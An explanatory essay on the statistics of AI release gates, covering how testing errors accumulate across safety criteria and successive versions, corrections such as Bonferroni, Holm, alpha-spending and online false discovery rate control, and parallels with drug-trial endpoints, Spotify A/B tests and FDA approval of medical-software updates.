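# Controlling cumulative error when AI systems are tested against many safety criteria repeatedly

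## How testing errors add up across criteria and versions

Developers of AI systems test each new version before releasing it. A *version* is one fixed model with fixed prompts, tools and settings. Changing any of these makes a new version, because even a modest change can alter behaviour substantially. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses. When the agent's underlying model was changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5, its rate of false findings on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. A *criterion* is one safety requirement with a measurable threshold, such as a rate of harmful answers below 1%. A *release gate* is the rule for deciding from the test results whether to release a version.

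Each test uses only a sample of prompts, so a version that gives harmful answers too often may happen to get prompts it handles well, and pass. The developer can make this unlikely on any single test, but such errors become likely over a long series of versions, each tested against many criteria. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, and *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) traces its recognition to a monograph by John Tukey. Geneticists who test hundreds of thousands of gene variants face the same problem, as do web companies that run tens of thousands of product experiments a year, as Robertson, Wason and Ramdas describe in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022). Work on applying these ideas to AI releases is more recent, with much of it dating from 2025 and 2026.

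### The gate as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from a claim, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it if the data fit it badly enough. For a release gate, the null hypothesis is that the version is unacceptable, and the developer may release the version only if the test rejects that claim. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, a monograph on choosing the settings of trained models, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) likewise start by presuming that each candidate's true risk exceeds the target. Under this presumption, a developer who tests a version too little cannot release it. Presuming that a version is safe until proven otherwise would reward weak testing, because a developer who tried five prompts would almost never find evidence against a version and could release nearly everything.

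The gate can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a criterion sets a 1% limit on harmful answers. Passing a version with a true rate of 1.2% is a *false release*, and failing a version with a true rate of 0.3% is a *false block*.

The usual measure of the evidence is the *p-value*, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. Suppose 400 test prompts produce no harmful answers. A version with a harm rate of exactly 1%, the lowest unacceptable rate, would achieve this with probability $0.99^{400}$, so the p-value is about 1.8%. With one harmful answer among the 400, it would be about 9%. Neither number is the probability that the version is unacceptable, though p-values are often misread that way. That probability also depends on how good the developer's versions tend to be.

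Before seeing the data, the developer sets a cut-off called the *test level*, usually written alpha. The developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below this level. At a level of 0.05, the developer releases the version with no harmful answers but not the version with one. This level limits the chance of a false release, in which an unacceptable version passes that test, to at most 5%.

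### How many clean trials it takes

The simplest gate releases a version only if nothing at all goes wrong in $n$ trials. A version that fails each trial independently with probability $p$ gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show at level alpha that the failure rate is below $p$, the developer therefore needs

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

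For $p$ = 1% and alpha = 0.05, 299 clean trials are enough, while 298 just miss because the probability is 5.004%. The required number is approximately $3/p$, the "rule of three", since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A threshold ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many trials. For a 0.1% rate, the number is 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this figure for critical errors in reading financial documents.

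Solving the same equation for $p$ gives an *upper confidence bound*, the largest failure rate that the data do not rule out. After $n$ clean trials it is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, or about 0.75% for 400 clean prompts. Comparing the bound with the threshold always leads to the same decision as comparing the p-value with alpha, but the bound is easier to read, and it can be surprisingly high. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an AI agent act unattended after a human reviewer has approved ten of its actions. Ten clean trials do not rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

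The rule protects against false releases but can also block acceptable versions. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, which for this gate is the chance that an acceptable version passes. A version with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the criterion's limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure 74% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, still acceptable, it passes 22% of the time. Running more trials helps if the developer also allows some failures. With 473 trials, the gate can tolerate one harmful answer at the same 0.05 level, and the power for the 0.1% version rises to 92%.

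These calculations assume that trials are independent and resemble real use, which is a strong assumption. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and the same problem arises with 299 paraphrases of a dozen prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three conditions for a conclusion about deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs distributed like those in deployment, and good behaviour that generalises beyond the test prompts. The zero-failure rule addresses only the first. Kaur finds that AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough for a 1% criterion. It is far smaller than the 2,995 prompts needed for a 0.1% criterion.

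### Evidence that survives repeated looks

The false-positive guarantee of a p-value holds only for one look at the data, at a time fixed beforehand, which is a problem for anyone who tests continually. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a drug trial with a permitted false-positive rate of 2.5% and twenty interim looks. Without correction for the repeated looks, the false-positive rate was between 13% and 15%.

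An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that avoids this. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes it as a betting score. For example, a bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more. Each harmless answer multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each harmful answer cuts it to a tenth. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, the bettor loses money on average. So when the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the dollar ever grows to twenty dollars is at most one in twenty. A gate with level 0.05 can therefore release the version once the e-value reaches $1/0.05 = 20$.

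In this example that takes 332 clean answers, 33 more than the zero-failure rule, but the developer may check after every prompt. A single harmful answer also no longer rules out a pass, because about 255 further clean ones make up for it. Ramdas and Wang stress that if a promising but inconclusive result leads someone to run a follow-up experiment, the two e-values can simply be multiplied. P-values from such a sequence are hard to combine, because the second experiment was run only because of the first result. This flexibility reduces power. In the simulated trial of Sokolova and Sokolov, the e-value rule detected a working drug 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a conventional design with a planned schedule of looks.

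### Twelve unacceptable versions

Now let the developer submit one version after another. Suppose that twelve of them are unacceptable, that the gate tests each at level 0.05, and that the tests are independent. Each version fails, as it should, with probability 0.95. All twelve fail with probability $0.95^{12}$, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

Farzaneh and Simeone give a similar example with a much stricter level of 0.01 per test, at which fifty tests together have a 39.5% chance of at least one error. Sun and colleagues give a general formula for the chance that at least one of $G$ bad versions passes when each passes with probability $\eta$. This chance is $1-(1-\eta)^G$, which approaches one as $G$ grows, however small $\eta$ is.

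A cruder calculation, the *union bound*, doesn't require the tests to be independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. For twelve tests, each with a 0.05 probability of error, the probability of at least one error is therefore at most 60%.

| Unacceptable versions tested at level 0.05 | Chance that at least one passes, if tests are independent | Union bound |
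|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 12 | 46% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | no information |

The union bound is useless from twenty versions on. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which covers controllers that keep training after deployment, notes that this eventually happens at any constant test level, because the levels add up to more than one after finitely many tests and the bound then guarantees nothing over the system's lifetime.

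These figures are worst cases. Only unacceptable versions can be falsely released, so if just three of the twelve were unacceptable, the chance of a false release would be 14%. The full 5% applies only to a version right on the threshold. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which deals with the repeated certification of deployed AI systems, therefore states its version of the formula for such boundary cases. Under the 299-trial rule, a version with a 2% harm rate passes about once in 420 attempts, and the chance that any of twelve such versions passes is less than 3%. The accumulated risk is mostly that of releasing something slightly too harmful. That is somewhat reassuring if the harm is rude answers, less so if the threshold marks the most harm anyone could tolerate, and not at all if many small breaches follow one another.

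The probability that reached 46% is the *familywise error rate*, the chance of at least one false rejection in a set or sequence of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value, over possible test outcomes, of the share of releases that are unacceptable, and the share counts as zero if nothing is released. Suppose a developer has released twenty versions and one was unacceptable. The gate has failed by the familywise standard, because one false release is enough, but only 5% of the releases were bad. The two measures are equal when every submitted version is unacceptable, because any release then makes the share 100%. They diverge as good versions are released, and a gate can have a low false discovery rate even when it is almost certain to release an unacceptable version at some point.

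### Related versions and repeated submissions

The independence formula requires test errors to be unrelated. They would be if every version were tested on fresh prompts by a flawless grader, even if the versions were nearly identical. Reused prompts and fallible graders make the errors related. For example, if a prompt set happens to contain few of the requests that a family of models handles badly, every model in the family will score better than it should.

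Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. The study compared separate models rather than successive versions of one system, but such versions usually have at least as much in common as two products of one company. The researchers also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a release gate, such a judge would pass the same kind of harmful answer in version after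 version. No choice of alpha corrects this, because the judge's verdicts are themselves wrong.

Comparisons with a common reference have a similar effect. Robertson and colleagues note that when drug trials add new treatments over time, the tests are dependent because the treatments share one control group. A gate has the same problem if it compares each candidate with the same measurements of the *incumbent*, the version now in use. If the incumbent did unusually badly when it was tested, every candidate looks good by comparison.

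Positive correlation between the tests lowers the chance that at least one of the twelve bad versions passes. If all twelve tests always give the same result, that chance is 5%, the same as for a single test, but whenever one bad version passes, all twelve do. The expected number of false releases is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, however strongly the tests are correlated. Developers rarely know how strong the correlation is, so the union bound is the safer basis for a guarantee, and most of the methods for release gates build on it. The bound requires each test's error rate to stay within its stated level, which can fail when developers choose updates adaptively and test them on old prompts.

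Resubmitting a failed version also counts as a new test. If a developer resubmits an unchanged borderline version with a new sample of 299 prompts each time, it has a 46% chance of passing within twelve attempts, the same as with twelve different versions. Small edits between attempts don't change this chance unless they improve the version. A developer may also retry in good faith, since the good version with the 0.1% harm rate passes on the first attempt 74% of the time and within two attempts 93% of the time. The test results don't distinguish these retries from those of a borderline version, so the count of tests must include every submission. Sun and colleagues count this way in their procedure, where each proposed update uses up part of the permitted error whether or not it passes.

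### Three templates

Nearly all the methods for keeping cumulative error in check follow one of three patterns.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error equally among a known number of tests. For a total of 5% and twelve versions, each version is tested at level 0.05/12, or about 0.42%. By the union bound, the chance of any false release among the twelve is then at most 5%, and Farzaneh and Simeone emphasise that this holds under any dependence between the tests. Under the zero-failure rule, each version now needs 546 clean trials instead of 299. The testing less than doubles, although the level is twelve times stricter, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. But the longer test is also harder for an acceptable version to pass. A version with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes 58% of the time instead of 74%. The correction also requires knowing the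 number of tests in advance, and few developers can say how many versions they will submit.

*Alpha-spending* removes that requirement. The developer fixes a total, the *lifetime error budget*, and gives each test a share of it, with shares that shrink so fast that even an endless series never adds up to more than the total. The simplest of many schedules halves the level each time: 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The promise is as strong as Bonferroni's: with probability at least 95%, no unacceptable version ever goes out, under any dependence and for any number of versions. Self-modifying systems are a natural use, and under *SGM* (2025) such a system adopts a change only on fresh evidence and within an allocated part of an error budget. The weakness is that later versions face ever harsher tests. With halving, the twelfth needs 1,126 clean trials. Robertson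 and colleagues point out that the chance of any given rejection tends to zero as the series goes on, and Xu and Ramdas (2021), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, use the term "alpha-death" for the stage at which hardly anything can pass any more. (In drug trials "alpha-spending" more often refers to repeated looks at a single hypothesis. The bookkeeping is the same.)

*Online false discovery rate control* limits the expected share of releases that are bad, rather than the chance of any bad release. "Online" means that the developer decides on each version as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow or what their results will be. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each release restores some. Under one widely used rule, as Xu and Ramdas explain, the test levels used so far may add up to at most the target rate times the number of releases so far. With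 a 5% target and ten releases, the total may reach 0.5, whereas alpha-spending would still allow only its original 0.05. A system that keeps producing good versions can therefore be tested at workable levels indefinitely. The guarantee is weaker, however. A hundred releases at a 5% target may include five bad ones on average, and *Conformance as a Distribution* states that a rule of this type leaves the familywise error rate uncontrolled. The guarantee also depends on stronger assumptions. Ramdas and colleagues list independent p-values as the condition for most of the powerful rules, and p-values from related versions may not be independent.

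### Criteria and versions accumulate differently

Testing one version against twelve criteria is often a different problem from the twelve tests of twelve versions described so far. If a version must pass every criterion to be released, one that violates a single criterion can be released only if the test for that criterion is wrong. The other eleven tests don't make that release more likely, but they do give an acceptable version eleven more chances to be wrongly held back. Each new version, however, is another chance for something unacceptable to be released. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the error budget across the sequence of updates. Within an update, they require every test scenario to pass and don't divide that update's share again by the number of scenarios.

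Whether a developer needs to correct for the number of criteria depends on what it wants to claim. A report that lists twelve upper bounds and asserts all of them at once does need the correction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that twelve bounds with 95% confidence each do not give 95% confidence in the whole list. The correction is unnecessary if the developer is only deciding whether to release or hold back a version under a rule that every criterion must pass. A developer with twelve criteria and twelve planned versions who divided 5% by 144 would need 793 clean trials on every criterion. Dividing by the twelve versions alone would require 546 and give the same protection against a false release.

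## Many criteria at one release: drug trials and product experiments

Drug regulators have long used the rule that every criterion must pass, without dividing the test level among the criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a drug by *endpoints*, the outcomes that a trial measures. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, gives migraine as an example. Under one approach, a migraine drug counts as effective only if it increases both the share of patients without headache pain two hours after the dose and the share without their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The FDA calls such endpoints *co-primary*. The company tests each one at the full level, usually 2.5% for a claim of benefit, because the trial succeeds only if every endpoint passes. The European medicines agency had already adopted the same rule.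 Its *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) justifies the rule on the ground that the company has no "opportunity to select the most favourable result".

When success on any one endpoint is enough, the company must correct for the number of endpoints. A burn drug, for example, might be worth approving if it either closes wounds faster or reduces scarring. A useless drug then has two chances to look effective, and with independent tests at 2.5% each, the chance of a false success is about 5%. With ten such endpoints, the FDA calculates that the chance is about 22%.

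Technology companies make a similar decision when they change a product. In an *A/B test*, a company gives the changed product to one random group of users and the current product to another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the streaming company Spotify decides whether to release a change. The change should improve *success metrics*, such as minutes of music played. It must not reduce *guardrail metrics*, such as minutes of podcasts played, by more than the *noninferiority margin*, the largest loss against the current version that the company will tolerate. The null hypothesis for a guardrail is that the loss is at least as large as the margin, so an experiment with too few users will normally fail the guardrail.

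Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes. With five success metrics, a change that improves nothing has five chances to show a false improvement, so the company divides a 5% significance level among them and tests each at 1%. It tests every guardrail at the full 5%, however many there are.

### Why the test level needs no division

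The proof takes one line. Suppose a version violates criterion $j$, and let $A_i$ be the event that it passes the test for criterion $i$. The gate has $m$ criteria and releases the version only if it passes all of them, so

$$\Pr(\text{release}) = \Pr(A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_m) \le \Pr(A_j) \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality holds because a version can't pass every test without passing test $j$. The second holds because test $j$ has level alpha. The bound is the same for any number of criteria and any dependence between the tests. The developer doesn't need to know which criterion the version violates, since the same argument works for each.

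Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis, that the version violates at least one criterion, is a union of possibilities, and the alternative is that the version meets every criterion. *Familial inference* (2022) traces the method to a 1982 paper by Berger. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) cites the same paper for the intuition that the researcher has only one chance to reject the null hypothesis wrongly.

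The true risk of a false release is often well below alpha. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) considers two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. The chance of passing both is $\alpha^2$, or 0.25% at a level of 0.05. But if a version is exactly at the limit on one criterion and well within the limits on all the others, it passes the other tests almost every time, so the chance of a false release is close to 5%.

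*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* attributes to Francis and Thunell a proposal to raise the level of each test, which would recover some of the power lost under the all-must-pass rule. The FDA has considered levels of 6% or 7% for co-primary endpoints and calls them unacceptable because they would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease. The same objection applies to a release gate, since at a level of 7%, a version with a single borderline violation could be released 7% of the time.

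The proof allows different levels for different criteria. If the test for criterion $j$ has level $\alpha_j$, a version that violates that criterion has at most an $\alpha_j$ probability of being released. A developer could test for help with weapons at 0.1% and for rude answers at 5%, and the levels wouldn't have to sum to a fixed total. With a 1% limit on harmful answers and no failures allowed, the stricter level takes 688 trials instead of 299.

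All of this applies to one submission of one version, and it requires each test to be valid on its own. If the grader fails to detect dangerous medical advice, sound tests of the other criteria don't correct that error.

### The price in blocked versions

Suppose a gate has twenty criteria, and an acceptable version passes each test with probability 95%. If the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability

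$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The gate therefore blocks nearly two out of three acceptable versions, although each test looks reliable. For an overall pass rate of 90%, each test needs a power of $0.9^{1/20}$, or about 99.5%.

The pass rate for an acceptable version can be higher or lower than it is under independence. If the twenty tests always agreed, it would be 95%. If the false blocks never coincided, their probabilities would add up to 20 × 5% = 100%, and no acceptable version would ever pass. EMEA tells drug companies to allow for this addition when they choose the size of a trial. Schultzberg and colleagues plan for it by dividing the permitted probability of a false block by the number of tests, which is the Bonferroni correction applied to false blocks. With 10% permitted and twenty criteria, each test may falsely block 0.5% of the time. This again means 99.5% power, but now the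 10% limit holds however the tests depend on one another.

In the FDA's smaller example, two independent co-primary endpoints with 80% power each succeed together only 64% of the time, so the agency suggests about 90% power for each. It also advises companies to think carefully before using more than two, because of the loss of power. A gate with twenty criteria is feasible only because adding test prompts costs much less than enrolling patients.

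The number of prompts needed depends on how far a version's true harm rates are below the limits. If the limit is 1% on each of twenty criteria, a version with a true rate of 0.1% on all of them passes each criterion 74% of the time under the rule of 299 trials without a failure, but passes all twenty only about once in 400 attempts. With about three times as many prompts, 913 per criterion, the rule can allow up to four harmful answers at the same 0.05 level, and the version passes all twenty about 95% of the time. A version with a true rate of 0.5% is also acceptable, but it would need roughly 5,000 prompts per criterion to pass all twenty nine times out of ten. Requiring a separate pass for each group of users also multiplies the number of tests a version must pass.

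Schultzberg and colleagues simulated Spotify's release rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four additional checks, running 100,000 experiments for each setting. In one setting, the change was an improvement and did no harm, and the aim was to release it 80% of the time. With independent metrics and no correction, it was released 26% of the time. Dividing alpha among the tests, which many people would try first, raised this only to 32%, while the recommended division of the false-block probability raised it to 86%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the three rates were 62%, 76% and 95%, so the recommended division overshot the target. Raising the power of one guardrail from 80% to the 96.7% that the rule requires also takes nearly twice as many users.

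Because of these requirements, people are tempted to leave criteria out. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would need too large a sample. If they still look at the metric when they decide, the risk of error remains, but the calculation no longer accounts for it. Leaving a criterion out of a safety gate removes the guarantee for the corresponding harm.

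Merging several outcomes into one also saves data. Heart trials often count death, heart attack and stroke as a single *composite endpoint*, which needs only one test. The FDA warns that a composite can improve while its most important component gets worse. An AI system's overall rate of harmful answers could likewise fall because the system has become more polite, even as its medical advice becomes more dangerous. A composite limit can usefully supplement separate limits on the worst harms, but it is a poor replacement for them.

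### Gates that look for harm

Under the reversed null hypothesis, a version is no more harmful than the incumbent, and the gate releases it unless some test detects harm. Rejecting the null hypothesis now blocks the version, so a false rejection is a false block. The test level limits only these false blocks, not false releases, which happen when the tests miss real harm.

If a version is exactly as safe as the incumbent on twenty criteria, independent tests at level 0.05 raise at least one false alarm with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who keeps losing good versions this way may reach for Bonferroni and test each criterion at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The overall false-alarm rate drops to about 5%, but each test becomes less sensitive. Consider a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic and an 80% chance of detecting a certain harm at level 0.05. The cut-off is 1.64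 standard errors, and the harm shifts the statistic by 2.49 on average. At level 0.0025 the cut-off rises to 2.81, and the power is

$$\Phi(2.49 - 2.81) \approx 37\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of missing the harm has gone from 20% to 63%.

The effect on the whole gate is even larger. Suppose the version has this harm on one criterion and is as safe as the incumbent on the other nineteen. The uncorrected gate releases it about 8% of the time, and the gate with Bonferroni releases it about 60% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates how well the uncorrected gate detects the harm, because many of its blocks are false alarms on other criteria. Bonferroni still makes this gate much looser, even though the correction sounds cautious.

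The two kinds of gate can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. The table compares them on one criterion with a 1% limit and 299 prompts. Here, the default assumption for the harm-detecting gate is that the harm rate is at most 1%.

| Gate | Harmful answers allowed | Pass rate at a true harm rate of 2% | Pass rate at a true harm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands proof of safety, level 0.05 | 0 | 0.2% | 74% |
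| Looks for harm, level 0.05 | 6 | 61% | almost 100% |
| Looks for harm, level 0.0025 | 9 | 92% | almost 100% |

Drug regulators face this problem with side effects, because a trial may compare dozens of them between treated and other patients. EMEA advises that a correction is "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests serve to flag possible risks. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats the point and adds that a lack of proof of harm does not prove there is none. The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which the FDA published in 1998, is milder. It accepts corrections in safety testing as a way to quantify false positives, but notes that missed harms are usually the greater concern, and it prefers confidence intervals for showing that there is no unacceptable difference. An interval shows when a trial was too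 small to rule out much.

When a company wants to make a formal safety claim, EMEA still treats the safety outcome like any other primary endpoint, so the ordinary rules apply. Whether they apply depends on the direction of the null hypothesis, not on what the outcome is called.

Without a correction, many of the alarms will be false, and EMEA accepts that someone must judge each one using what is known about the drug. AI developers can easily get fresh prompts, so they can also retest any criterion that raises an alarm and block the version only if the second test raises one too. With two independent tests at 0.05, the false-alarm rate per criterion is 0.0025, the same as with Bonferroni, but the chance of catching the harm in the example is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% instead of 37%. This adds little testing, since a harmless version triggers an average of one retest for every twenty criteria.

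Spotify runs *deterioration tests* alongside its guardrails to check whether any metric has become significantly worse. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the significance level for deterioration tests among all of them. For metrics that are also guardrails, the added test can't increase the chance of a false release, because it can only block a release. It is useful when the noninferiority margin is too generous, since a metric can be significantly worse than before and still be within the margin.

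Some metrics, like the paper's example of the share of users who experience a crash, have only a deterioration test. With fourteen such tests, as in the simulation, each has a level of about 0.36%. If a one-sided normal test at the 5% level would catch a given rise in crashes 80% of the time, the same test at 0.36% would catch it only 42% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant deterioration test is no evidence of safety and that a guardrail would be more rigorous. They defend their choice as practical because experimenters don't have to choose a margin and the company still catches major declines. That seems reasonable for a music app, but it would be hard to defend for a criterion whose violation could injure someone.

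### When the number of criteria does matter

A developer that publishes a separate claim for each criterion a version passes needs the correction, even if its gate demands proof of safety. A version at the unacceptable limit on all twenty criteria has a 64% chance of producing at least one false claim. Similarly, the FDA requires a company that wants to claim additional benefits on a drug's label to include the endpoints for those benefits in its plan for controlling the overall error rate. A developer that publishes its claims only when the version passes every test needs no correction, because any false claim then requires a false release.

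A rule such as "pass 18 of 20" also changes the calculation. Suppose the developer regards a version as acceptable if it truly meets at least eighteen criteria. The unacceptable version most likely to pass just barely violates three criteria and easily meets the other seventeen. It is released if it passes at least one of those three tests by chance, which has probability $1-0.95^3$, or 14%. Testing each criterion at 0.05/3 brings the risk back under 5%. If all twenty criteria are essential, however, no correction can fix the rule, because a version could violate two of them by any margin and still pass the other eighteen.

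It also matters whether a developer chooses its criteria and tests before seeing the results. A developer might test for dangerous medical advice with five different prompt sets and then make the most favourable one the official test. If the results were independent, a borderline version would pass 23% of the time. Dividing alpha by five would fix this if the developer counted every prompt set it tried. But no choice of alpha can correct for dropping a criterion because the version failed it. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify all endpoints and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan once they know which patients received the drug.

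### Dividing the error: Bonferroni, weights and Holm

Suppose a developer publishes separate safety claims on four criteria and wants at most a 5% chance of making any false claim. *Bonferroni* gives each test an equal share, 1.25%. *Weighted Bonferroni* allows unequal shares that add up to 5%, and the guarantee still holds because the union bound depends only on the sum. The FDA gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as an example. The developer must fix the weights before seeing the results.

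A drug trial can assign a large share of the allowed error to its most important endpoint, to improve the chance of demonstrating that benefit. A larger share also raises the risk of a false claim, so a cautious developer making safety claims assigns the smallest share to the worst harm. The table shows one such division with invented p-values.

| Criterion | p-value | Bonferroni | Weighted Bonferroni | Holm |
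|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 0.3% | 1.25%: pass | 0.5%: pass | 1.25%: pass |
| Dangerous medical advice | 1.1% | 1.25%: pass | 1%: fail | 1.67%: pass |
| Privacy leaks | 1.4% | 1.25%: fail | 1.5%: pass | 2.5%: pass |
| Rude answers | 6% | 1.25%: fail | 2%: fail | 5%: fail |

With these weights, the developer can no longer claim that the system passes on medical advice, because it required stronger evidence for that criterion. It can now claim a pass on privacy, where it required less evidence.

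The safest division may not require the fewest trials. Suppose the failure rate limit is 0.1% for help with weapons and 1% for rude answers, with no failures allowed in testing. The levels in the table then require 5,296 clean trials for weapons and 390 for rudeness. Swapping the two levels would require 3,911 and 528, a saving of 1,247 trials, but it would quadruple the permitted risk of a false claim about weapons. Stricter limits require more trials, and the worst harms tend to have the strictest limits, so a developer that minimises the number of trials will be pushed towards accepting a higher risk of false claims about the worst harms.

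*Holm's procedure* uses the same 5% but can support more claims than Bonferroni, and never supports fewer. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/4. If it passes, the next is compared with 5%/3, then 5%/2, and finally the full 5%. The procedure stops at the first failure, and all remaining criteria fail too. In the example, it supports three claims where Bonferroni supports two. Like Bonferroni, it works under any dependence between the tests. In a weighted version, the share of each successful test is redistributed to the remaining criteria.

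The levels can rise without increasing the overall risk. Suppose the version violates $k$ of the four criteria. When the procedure first wrongly passes one of these, every criterion it passed earlier was truly met, so at least $k$ criteria are still waiting and the level is at most 5%/$k$. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the $k$ violated criteria to have a p-value of 5%/$k$ or less. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most $k$ × 5%/$k$ = 5%.

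Despite this advantage, Schultzberg and colleagues chose Bonferroni for Spotify. The significance level that Holm uses for each test depends on the other results, which makes it harder to plan the sample size, and the matching confidence intervals are complicated and sometimes have no finite limit. In their experience, experimenters who don't understand a method plan worse experiments, and this outweighs the gain in power. Holm also requires sorting all the p-values, so a developer can use it once all the tests of one version finish, but not across a series that includes versions it hasn't built yet.

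## Updates to medical software: approval rules that prevent gradual decline

A program that reads brain scans can improve as its manufacturer trains it on more patients, but someone must decide whether to release each retrained version. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed each later update separately. In 2019 the agency proposed a faster route, in which a manufacturer would agree on a testing procedure in advance and could then release any update that passed, without another review. The proposal did not specify the statistical rules. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed two sets of such rules and compared them with simpler ones in simulations.

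They let the manufacturer propose any change, including harmful ones. A well-meaning company can submit a worse version because it overfitted its training data or wanted a cheaper model with fewer inputs. Companies have also changed drugs and devices mainly to extend a patent, to sell a supposedly better product, or to make comparison harder for competitors.

### What counts as an acceptable update

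One of the paper's examples is ContaCT, which checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. Its two main endpoints are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a blockage whom it flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without one whom it does not flag. In the manufacturer's study, sensitivity was 87% and specificity was 89%.

Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is noninferior on every endpoint and superior on at least one. If $m_k(f)$ is the true value of endpoint $k$ for the old version $f$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the noninferiority margin for that endpoint, the new version $f'$ must satisfy

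$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

If the margin is five percentage points, an update that gains three points of sensitivity and loses two of specificity is acceptable. Here too, the manufacturer has to prove that the update is acceptable.

The margin allows approval of a model that finds many more blockages but raises a few more false alarms, which may be much better for patients. A margin of zero would block that model. It would also make it very hard to approve a version that improves one endpoint and leaves the other unchanged, because no amount of data can prove that two values are exactly equal. If the two versions are equally good on an endpoint, halving the margin requires about four times as much data.

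The second condition also has a drawback. An update that only fixes a security hole or makes the software faster improves neither sensitivity nor specificity, so it can't qualify unless the manufacturer makes security or speed an endpoint.

### How small losses accumulate

Suppose the first version has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the margin is five points. Each update lowers one endpoint by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which one falls.

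| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Update 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| Update 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it. But the second update is worse than the original on both endpoints, and the tenth is outside the margin on both. A manufacturer that used the whole margin each time, with only a tiny gain on the other endpoint, would reach 50% on both after twelve updates, which is no better than chance.

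This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug research, where it can happen if each new drug only has to be noninferior to the latest one. Unlike the accumulating errors described so far, it can happen even if every test in the table is correct. A perfect test with unlimited data would approve all twenty updates, so a stricter test level doesn't help.

Gradual decline can occur when a gate compares each candidate with the incumbent, because the reference changes with each approved update. Spotify's guardrails compare each change with the current product, so they could let a metric slip in the same way. A criterion with a fixed limit, such as a harmful-answer rate below 1%, doesn't have this problem because the limit is the same for every version.

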